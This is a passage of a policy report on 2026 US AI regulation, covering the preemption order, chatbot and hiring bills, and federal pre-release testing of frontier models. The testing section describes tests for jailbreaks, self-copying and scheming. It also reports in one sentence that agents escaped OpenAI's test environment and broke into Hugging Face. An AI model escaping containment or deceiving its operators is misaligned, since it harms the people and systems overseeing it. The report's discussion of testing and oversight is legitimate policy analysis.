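The penalty concerns the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, which pays for internet connections in underserved places. A state whose laws are on the Commerce list is to lose its claim to the money left over once the networks are paid for, as far as federal law allows. Without a list, no state is disqualified. Commerce also missed the March deadline for issuing the funding rules.

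A separate, broader clause directs every agency to consider whether it can withhold discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws unless they sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while they receive the money. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, found no sign that the administration had withheld anything, and no case appears to have come to light since. If an agency tries it, the state can argue that Congress, which controls federal spending, never attached such a condition to the grant.

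The order directs the chair of the **Federal Communications Commission (FCC)**, which regulates telephone, broadcast and other communications networks, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the only agency task in the order that could replace state duties on developers with a federal one. The chair, Brendan Carr, had already suggested blocking state AI laws in September 2025, but experts doubted that the FCC had the authority, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025).

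That December, 23 state attorneys general opposed the idea. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* reports their argument that the state laws, on subjects such as rent-setting software and consumer scams, had nothing to do with operating telecommunications networks. Carr later told Congress that the agency would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. The order's deadline for opening one is 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, and no proceeding appears to have begun.

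The FTC published its proposed statement on implied preemption on July 1, almost four months late. Its main example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, as Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out. Stateline's reporters asked the FTC which current state or city laws it thought broke federal law and got no answer. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

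On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page legislative framework. In it, the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's approach, and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. Axios found the framework more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

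The executive order barred the recommendation from proposing to preempt lawful state rules on child safety, on most data center matters, or on how state governments buy and use AI. Officials could add other exceptions. None of the three named exceptions would protect the RAISE Act or California's SB 53 from preemption.

These exceptions limit only what the White House may ask of Congress. The order does not stop the litigation task force from challenging child safety laws, although several summaries treated child safety as exempt from the whole campaign. The White House separately promised not to target state laws that protect consumers and children. The Minnesota filing is hard to reconcile with that promise, since a ban on fake nudes protects both groups.

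In a year, the order has led to one intervention, one supporting brief, an unfinished policy statement and a short memo to Congress, but no court ruling against a state law. It also didn't discourage legislatures much. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans, the Future of Privacy Forum's Justine Gluck told the Associated Press. The White House may have had more effect by calling legislators in Republican states about bills it disliked, an effort Axios described as a game of whack-a-mole. Such calls leave little public record, so it is hard to judge how many bills they stopped.

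### The constitutional arguments

The order suggests suing states on the grounds that their AI laws burden interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations, and it directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel speech. These legal arguments would fare differently against the frontier laws than against Colorado's.

**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not unduly restrict that trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the matter. Morrison Foerster (2025) expects the task force to use this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law is most vulnerable if it favors local businesses, but courts can also strike it down if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

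The frontier laws don't favor local businesses, and California's applies equally to the many AI companies based there. A challenger would therefore have to argue that the burden is excessive, much as xAI complained of Colorado's "onerous, nationwide requirements". The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, even though almost all the affected farms were in other states and would have to change their barns to keep selling to Californians. If a state can impose that rule, it can probably require a developer to publish a safety framework. The argument would be much stronger if two states imposed contradictory rules, so that no company could sell the same model in both. But the three frontier laws differ mostly in their deadlines and paperwork,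 and a company can satisfy them all by following the strictest.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business disclose plain facts about its product, but stricter about laws that make it give an opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of two of the state's laws on this basis. One made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, and the other made online services assess whether their designs could harm children.

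Those decisions are a problem for SB 53. A model's release date and the theft of its weights are facts, but a developer's account of which risks could be catastrophic, and how much risk is acceptable, is much closer to the opinions that the Ninth Circuit protected. The state can reply that it doesn't prescribe the answer and that companies were publishing such documents before the law required them. Even if that reply fails, a court could strike down the framework requirement and leave confidential incident reporting in place. Of the theories in the order, this one seems most likely to succeed against a frontier law.

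Winning with the First Amendment argument would also be awkward for the administration, because the amendment restricts Congress and federal agencies as much as it restricts the states. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that Congress had ordered, which made companies declare whether their products had been found free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Congo. If a court held that California may not make a developer describe its approach to catastrophic risk, the same duty in a federal bill would be in doubt, as would the disclosure standard that the order asks the FCC to consider.

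The FTC's proposal has drawn a similar objection. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that the proposal would make it the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant who also commented on the proposal, told Stateline that a federal attempt to define a "neutral" output raises the same concern about compelled speech.

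A challenge to a state AI law on the ground that it conflicts with federal law can succeed when the conflict is with an existing federal statute. In August 2025, for example, a federal judge struck down a California law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. The law conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

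The FTC has a weaker statute, the FTC Act. According to PPC Land, the agency reasons that a state ban on algorithmic discrimination pushes developers to adjust outputs that would otherwise be accurate. A developer that does this without disclosing it, while advertising its product as accurate, deceives its customers, which the Act forbids. In the FTC's view, federal law therefore overrides the state law, because a state cannot require what a federal statute prohibits.

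A developer could obey both laws by adjusting its model and telling customers that it has done so, so the conflict arises only if it makes the change "quietly". The factual premise is also doubtful because, as Tech Policy Press noted, the original Colorado law did not expressly require companies to build in bias. The FTC Act contains no clause preempting state law, and states have enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside it for decades.

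Even if a court accepted the whole argument, it would have no reason to apply it to the RAISE Act, which doesn't tell developers to change a model's outputs. The equal protection claim against Colorado wouldn't help against the frontier laws either, because they have nothing to do with race or sex. The administration has chosen to fight over discrimination and fake nudes, and its arguments there would do little to weaken the laws on catastrophic risk.

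### One national rule

There are stronger arguments for a uniform rule than reducing paperwork. When a large state's rules end up governing the whole country, they bind people who never voted for its legislators. A stolen model or an engineered pathogen would also be a national emergency, and the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise to judge such dangers, which emergency offices in California and Illinois mostly lack. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to MultiState figures that S&P Global Market Intelligence cites. A small company without a legal department could struggle to find out which of them apply to it.

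States have a good answer on frontier safety. Most of those 145 laws concern other subjects. California's and New York's frontier laws date from that year, and the one Illinois added in 2026 shares most of their text. The heaviest duties in all three fall on large developers, which can afford lawyers. The laws also have support in both parties. Illinois legislators passed theirs almost unanimously, and *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports that a technology trade association's own survey found bipartisan interest at the state level.

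National expertise is a good reason for Congress to write a national rule, but a poor reason to suspend state rules while no national one exists, as the moratorium would have done. Many state officials would welcome federal legislation. On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development* (2026). Five days later, Charles's *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (2026) reported that Blanche, whose department runs the litigation task force, said of new AI laws, "We don't need it," and thought existing law was enough.

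## Proposals that reach companies deploying AI: Blackburn's draft and the chatbot bills

An employer, bank or landlord that buys a finished AI model would have almost no duties under the frontier bills. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the main duties in the June discussion draft fall on companies that train frontier models and take in more than $50 million a year. The FRONTIER Act leaves out companies that only deploy models. That division makes sense for engineered pathogens but misses more everyday harms, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot or a model wrongly ranking a job application last. Federal duties on those subjects would have to come from other proposals. The largest is a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, who moved to strike the moratorium from the budget bill in 2025.

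### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Blackburn released the draft on March 18, 2026. It runs to nearly 300 pages because it collects bills that senators of both parties had already written. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* lists several: Lindsey Graham's on Section 230, Josh Hawley's on chatbots, Richard Durbin's on product liability, Chris Coons's on digital copies of people's voices and faces, and Blackburn's own Kids Online Safety Act. "The president asked me to take a shot at drafting this," Blackburn told a Senate hearing that day. A White House spokesperson did not comment directly on the draft, and two days later the White House published its own framework.

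The draft's first title would impose a duty of care on companies that develop AI chatbots. They would have to "exercise reasonable care" in designing and operating them, to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to users. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the FTC could pursue a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice. The law firm's opening summary mentions a duty on developers and deployers, but Roll Call and the trade publication MeriTalk describe it as a duty on chatbot developers. The duty would probably apply to a company that builds a companion app on a rented model, since that company designs and operates the chatbot, but it would not apply to an accounting firm whose staff consult a chatbot. Senate negotiators returned to the idea of a duty of care in the autumn.

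Other deployers face more risk from the liability provisions, which come from Durbin's AI LEAD Act. Suppose a clinic buys a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and a patient suffers lasting damage because the model's assessment of her symptoms was wrong. She could sue the developer for negligence, for breach of warranty, or under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. She could claim for financial loss and psychological anguish as well as physical injury. In many states, people who sue over a product's design must show that a safer design was feasible, and few outsiders could do that for a large AI model. The draft would lift this requirement where the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

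The clinic's liability would depend largely on whether it had substantially modified the model or deliberately misused it. If it had, the law would treat it as a developer. If the clinic and the developer had both contributed to the injury, the patient could collect the whole award from either of them. Contract terms that waived rights or unreasonably limited liability would have no force.

These rules discourage deployers from modifying models they buy, even when a change would benefit the public. If a clinic retrained a model that kept missing heart attacks in women, it might have "substantially modified" the model and could then be liable for defects inherited from the vendor.

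As a standalone bill, the AI LEAD Act had not moved past introduction by the summer, according to Steptoe. Neither had Lummis's RISE Act, which takes the opposite approach. Durbin retires from the Senate in January (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*), so Hawley will need a new partner to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act.

Graham's contribution would repeal Section 230 two years after the draft became law. Section 230 protects companies from many lawsuits over their users' posts, but it is unclear whether it also covers text that a company's own chatbot writes. Repeal would remove the defense either way. Review sites, neighborhood forums and other businesses that have little to do with AI would also lose their protection.

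The draft also requires audits, though they are very different from those in Illinois. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems would have to hire independent auditors every year to look for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Blackburn sees a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures" in AI systems. The audit reports would go to the FTC. Employees working on high-risk systems would also need yearly ethics training.

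Blackburn's draft would not produce the "one federal rulebook" she promised, because its titles differ in how they treat state law. Some provisions would override state laws that conflict with them. The titles on children's safety and AI companions would set minimum standards that states could exceed. The title on digital replicas would displace state claims, with exceptions for older state laws and for laws on sexual or election-related fakes. The draft also has a general savings clause that preserves any "generally applicable law", including common law and the rules for particular industries. Barnes & Thornburg thinks many state laws on bias audits, transparency and algorithmic accountability might survive for that reason, and warns clients not to assume they can drop their state compliance programs.

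Blackburn's draft would therefore be a bad deal for companies that want a single national rule. They would take on new federal duties, lawsuits and audits, and still have to follow much of the state law they complain about. The draft also conflicts with the approach of Representative Obernolte, co-author of the June draft, who strongly favors regulating AI sector by sector, according to MeriTalk.

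Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when it came out, and she does not appear to have done so since. Several committees could claim jurisdiction over it. It also covers so many subjects, including copyright, political bias, layoffs and the electricity costs of data centers, that most senators could find something to oppose. Two of its components, the Kids Online Safety Act and Hawley's GUARD Act on chatbots, have since made progress as separate bills.

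### The chatbot bills

The GUARD Act is one of five major chatbot proposals that the Future of Privacy Forum counted in June. The proposals mostly regulate whoever offers a chatbot to the public, so they would apply to a start-up that licenses its model from a large laboratory instead of training its own.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main duties | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAT Act (S. 2714, H.R. 7218) | Husted, Lawler | Verify users' ages and protect minors | Introduced |
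| GUARD Act (S. 3062, H.R. 8623) | Hawley, Blumenthal, Moore, Foushee | Verify ages; keep AI companions from minors; tell all users that the chatbot is not human or a licensed professional | Cleared Senate Judiciary Committee, April 30, 2026 |
| SAFE BOTs Act (H.R. 6489) | Houchin | Tell minors that the chatbot is an AI system and gives no licensed professional advice | Passed the House inside the KIDS Act, June 29, 2026 |
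| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | Markey | No advertising to minors; limits on the chatbot's memory of them | Cleared Senate Commerce Committee, August 5, 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff | Family accounts for children under 13; parental consent for teenagers | Cleared Senate Commerce Committee, August 5, 2026 |

The GUARD Act is the strictest of the five. It would ban AI companions for minors, even if their parents approved. Senator Hawley's office reports in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the committee vote was unanimous, and the law firm Covington counted seventeen cosponsors from both parties. The bill would also create criminal offenses. Under an amendment before the Senate Judiciary Committee, a company could be fined up to $250,000 per offense if it made a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly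 disregarding, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. Blackburn's draft capped fines for similar offenses at $100,000.

Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act would let parents decide whether their children use chatbots. The April text, the *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would allow a child under 13 to use a covered chatbot only through a family account and would require a parent's verifiable consent for a teenager. Through the family account, the parent could limit the child's hours, turn off notifications, rewards and purchases, and decide how long the chatbot may draw on earlier conversations. The parent could also read a full record of the child's conversations with the chatbot. Every setting would default to its most protective level, and companies would have to close the accounts of known minors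 whose parents had not signed up or consented.

The version that cleared committee in August would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would have to refer suicidal children to crisis services and notify the parents if the child had a family account.

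The April text covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, and it excludes chatbots limited to customer service, business operations or teaching. It would therefore not cover a bank's help bot. It might also not cover a social network with a companion chatbot built into its app, since the network's primary function is something else.

The bills also differ on how a company should find out who is a minor. The CHAT Act, formally the U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025), and the GUARD Act both require age verification. The CHATBOT Act expressly does not, and its duties apply only when the company knows a user is young or should have gathered it from the circumstances. For example, a company could not easily claim ignorance if a user asked for help with eighth-grade homework every night. This knowledge standard would miss some children, but verification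 requires adults to prove their age too, often by giving identification to a company that also holds their private conversations.

The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can retain and use what a minor has told it. Senators argued over the time limit, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period, arguing that a chatbot that remembers is a better language tutor. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that unlimited memory puts children at risk. The committee also removed the bill's private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), so families could not sue under the bill and would depend on officials to bring cases.

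Lawmakers keep introducing new chatbot bills, often with the same senators as sponsors. John Curtis and Adam Schiff, who helped introduce the CHATBOT Act in April, followed it with the SAFE KIDS Act in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Jon Husted, sponsor of the CHAT Act, joined Andy Kim in July on a bill to stop chatbots from engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A House bill from Kevin Mullin, also called the CHATBOT Act, targets chatbots that falsely claim to hold professional licenses.

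Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy ineffective ideas from social media regulation, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose would rely instead on parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Civil liberties groups say the GUARD Act's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven partner groups objected that the August bills set no enforceable rules on transparency or discrimination that would protect people of all ages, according to Liu. This is the main limit of the bills as a group, since most of them would do nothing for an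 adult whom a lender's model turns down.

Three of the five bills have cleared a Senate committee, and the SAFE BOTs Act has passed the House as part of the KIDS Act. The chatbot disclosure rule is one of the few new duties for companies deploying AI that either chamber has approved, and it requires little of them.

The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. Its sponsors won that majority by omitting the most divisive provisions. The act leaves out a duty of care for platforms, which is the core of the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, and the preemption of state AI laws that many Senate Republicans and technology companies want. Supporters describe the package as a federal floor, but a bipartisan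 group of 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit their power to enforce stronger state protections.

The House and Senate had not settled their differences by October, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). In mid-November, senators were looking to the annual defense bill as a way to pass such measures. An amendment to the Senate version contains a bill by Hawley and Durbin that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. Mollenkamp names no chatbot bill among the measures attached to the defense bill. On November 25, Congress had three weeks left and still had to fund the government, as Hagen (2026) reported in *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck*. A chatbot law would probably have to pass as part of a larger bill this year. Otherwise, the sponsors must start again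 in January.

### Decisions about jobs, loans and homes

Proposals on automated decisions have made much less progress. Steptoe's tracker listed all the main ones as only introduced in the summer.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act, from Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Ron Wyden, would direct the FTC to require impact assessments, in which a company examines what a system decides, what data it relies on and whether its mistakes harm some groups more than others. The bill covers both the automated system and the "augmented critical decision process", meaning the whole procedure in which a company uses the system to decide, for example, whom to hire or lend to. Including the whole procedure matters for deployers because a vendor can test its model on sample data, but only the employer can see how its managers use the scores.

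Clarke's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, with Senator Edward Markey, would establish protections against biased algorithms and let people sue companies that violate their rights. The two bills complement each other because assessments can catch patterns that no single applicant could detect, and lawsuits can compensate people the assessments fail to protect.

Narrower bills cover particular decisions. Representative Greg Casar's Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act would bar companies from using surveillance data and automated systems to set customized prices. Markey's Right to Override Act would protect doctors and nurses who overrule a model's recommendation. Such an override is a kind of appeal, but the clinician controls it rather than the patient.

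The closest state comparison is Colorado's 2024 law, which combined most of these ideas. It would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, carry out impact assessments and tell people when an AI system was helping to make a decision about them. People the system turned down could have learned the reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human reviewer where feasible. The legislature postponed the start to June 30, 2026, and then replaced the law before that date, so companies never had to comply.

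Clarke's two bills would therefore require more than Colorado still does, since the state now relies mainly on notices. Their lead sponsors are all Democrats. Opponents could also use the Justice Department's equal protection argument against a federal statute, because the Constitution requires Congress, like the states, to treat people equally.

Colorado's retreat shows how difficult impact assessments are to defend politically before they start. It does not prove that they fail, since nobody had to carry one out under the law. Their costs are easy to describe and fall on thousands of ordinary employers and lenders. A small company that bought its model may not understand it well enough to assess it, and a careless company that is allowed to assess itself may produce a reassuring document. Notices cost less, but a rejected applicant who learns only that "an automated system" was involved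 has little to act on. Reasons and an appeal would be more useful, and a company can offer both without knowing how the model works internally, if the vendor supplies the main factors behind each score.

### Reporting layoffs

Layoff reporting has support in both parties. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Hawley and the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would make major companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Blackburn's draft includes it, with quarterly reports on hiring as well as layoffs. The June discussion draft's main duty for ordinary deployers was different. Employers would have had to give 60 days' notice when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, estimate the share of job losses that AI caused, and describe any retraining they had offered. Connecticut has enacted a simpler rule that requires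 employers filing mass layoff notices to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI.

These measures would give the government figures it now lacks, but none would stop a company from replacing workers. The figures would also depend on each company's own explanation of its decisions. An executive who wants to impress investors may credit AI with cuts that falling sales made necessary, while one who fears bad publicity may blame falling sales for cuts that AI caused. Connecticut's yes-or-no question is easier to answer honestly than a percentage. A quarterly report would cover jobs that a company never fills, which neither layoff notice does.

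### An employer with a bought hiring model

A publicly traded retailer might buy a model to rank applicants for store jobs and use it as delivered. If the model ranks a well-qualified 58-year-old too low for an interview, federal law already forbids age discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a model does the ranking. But the applicant may never learn that a model was involved, and she can't see how it treated other applicants her age.

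The frontier laws and bills would add nothing to the retailer's duties, and they would apply to the vendor only if it had trained a frontier model.

Under Blackburn's draft, the applicant could try to sue the vendor over her lost earnings. The retailer would face liability as a developer if it had retrained the model on records of its own past hires, a natural way to adapt such a tool but one that can teach it the prejudices in those records. If the law classed hiring models as high-risk, the vendor would need a yearly audit, but the auditors would look for political bias and might never test for age bias.

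The chatbot bills don't apply to a ranking model. If the retailer also used a chatbot to conduct first interviews, the CHATBOT Act's exception for business operations would probably exempt it, but the GUARD Act might still require the chatbot to disclose that it was not human.

The retailer would have the most obligations under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require it to assess its hiring process under the FTC's rules. That should mean comparing how often older and younger applicants with similar records reach an interview. The retailer would need the vendor's cooperation, so a sensible buyer would write access to test results into the purchase contract. Under the AI Civil Rights Act, the applicant herself could sue if the ranking had violated her rights. Colorado's current law would mainly entitle her to a notice, while the 2024 version would have given her the reasons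 for the rejection and a chance to appeal.

If the model works well and the retailer dismisses 400 recruiters, the June draft would require it to give them 60 days' notice, identify the AI involved, estimate how many of the 400 jobs were lost to it and describe any retraining. The Hawley and Warner bill would require it to report the job losses to the Labor Department. If the recruiters worked in Connecticut, the retailer would have to tell the state that AI had played a part, but it could still dismiss them.

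## Government testing of models before release: one mandatory bill and one voluntary order

Unlike the bills on chatbots, hiring or layoffs, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the government examine models before their release, by requiring developers of the largest ones to take part in federal testing. It has not become law. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 invites developers to share models with the government. Within a month of the signing, the government had restricted access to advanced models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

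### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Hawley introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up a testing program. The department is a plausible choice because it runs the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and already has supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with clearances.

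The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, unlike the state laws, has no revenue test. Anyone who designs, owns or "substantially modifies" such a model for commercial use counts as a developer, and the duties begin when a company takes steps to start the training run. A small company that heavily retrained a very large open model could therefore have the same obligations as Google.

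The Senate bill would require a developer to participate in the program and hand over whatever the energy secretary requested, including the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. A month of refusal would cost at least $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act.

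The tests would be standardized and classified. Testers would have to try jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety controls) at least as strong as those expected in the real world, with attackers as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. They would collect data on a model's potential as a weapon, its ability to copy itself and its tendency to scheme, which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate it. Outside assessors would also run blind evaluations where feasible.

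The bill sets no penalty for a bad test result. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks and could still release the model. The ban on deployment applies only to developers that don't participate or that withhold material. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, so a short-staffed department could leave a cooperative company unsure whether it had participated enough to release its model. Since "deployment" means giving access to someone outside the company, the ban would not have stopped the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

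The program makes more sense as a way to gather evidence for a stricter law. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing and monitoring the hardware used to train large models. The program would also develop options, including "potential nationalization", to use if AI far beyond human ability seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

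The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and does not appear to have received a vote. It will lapse in January.

### From Mythos to the June order

In December 2025 the administration told its agencies to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. Six months later it wanted to see new models before their release, mainly because they could be used to attack computer systems. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to a small group of partners, under Project Glasswing. According to Mondaq (2026), Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the order because both could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale.

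By the end of April, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On May 5 the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The administration withdrew an earlier version of the order when technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). That draft asked for access to models up to 90 days before release. The order that Trump signed on June 2 asks for up to 30 days, Tom's Hardware reported.

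### What the order asks for

The testing provisions in the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concern only hacking ability. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were to develop a classified benchmark and a threshold. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The order has no test for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, so a model that could help someone obtain a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

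Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the agencies access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners. The order sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one, so a company that follows the process could still face a delay of several months.

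Like the Senate bill, the order does not specify what should follow a bad result. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it disclaims any intent to create a licensing or preclearance regime. But the disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30 days. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) was right to see "mandatory implications" in this formally voluntary framework.

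The strongest argument for early access under the order is that it would let hospitals, banks and utilities use a powerful model to find and fix flaws before criminals have anything comparable. The order therefore created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the work of finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. It was due in early July and started about two weeks late.

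### An unpublished framework

The White House finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline, an official told Semafor, and briefed companies on it three days later. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The White House then decided not to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended the briefings.

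According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The sources said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models, which anyone can download, once they are released. The framework therefore does not cover the leading Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen.

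Open models should be tested before release because restricting them afterward would be largely futile. A developer can shut off access to a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Senate bill handles this better because it counts an open release as a deployment, though it would still be hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing.

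Only some of what the government is keeping secret is classified. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too, with officials sharing it "as appropriate". The framework itself is not classified, but a White House official told Axios that this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The government hasn't named the trusted partners or published any criteria for choosing them.

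In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, stresses the effect on competition because officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. A start-up could spend months training a model without knowing whether the government would want to review it, while its largest competitors have read the rules. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and no public version appears to have come out since.

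The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds a different weakness. The NSA's director has the final say on both the standard and which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the government to publish its criteria for trusted partners, which wouldn't weaken security because the criteria would describe the partners, not the tests.

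### Have officials held up releases?

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* states that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for a federal law that would replace this practice, so its claim needs support from other sources. A good deal of other evidence supports it, although some of that evidence concerns access to a model rather than its release.

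The best-documented case began on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the export control directive on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The company needed a license before giving any foreign national access, even one of its own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including those in the United States, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

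Commerce did not publish the directive, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets Commerce tell a company in a private letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chipmakers about particular customers in China, but never one that covered every foreign national. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about reported ways to jailbreak the models. The company called these vulnerabilities minor and said other developers' models had them too.

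If that was true, it is hard to see why only Anthropic received a letter. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was singling it out. No public evidence settles whether it was, largely because Commerce never explained itself. Commerce authorized release to specific trusted partners, then withdrew the controls altogether on June 30. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people.

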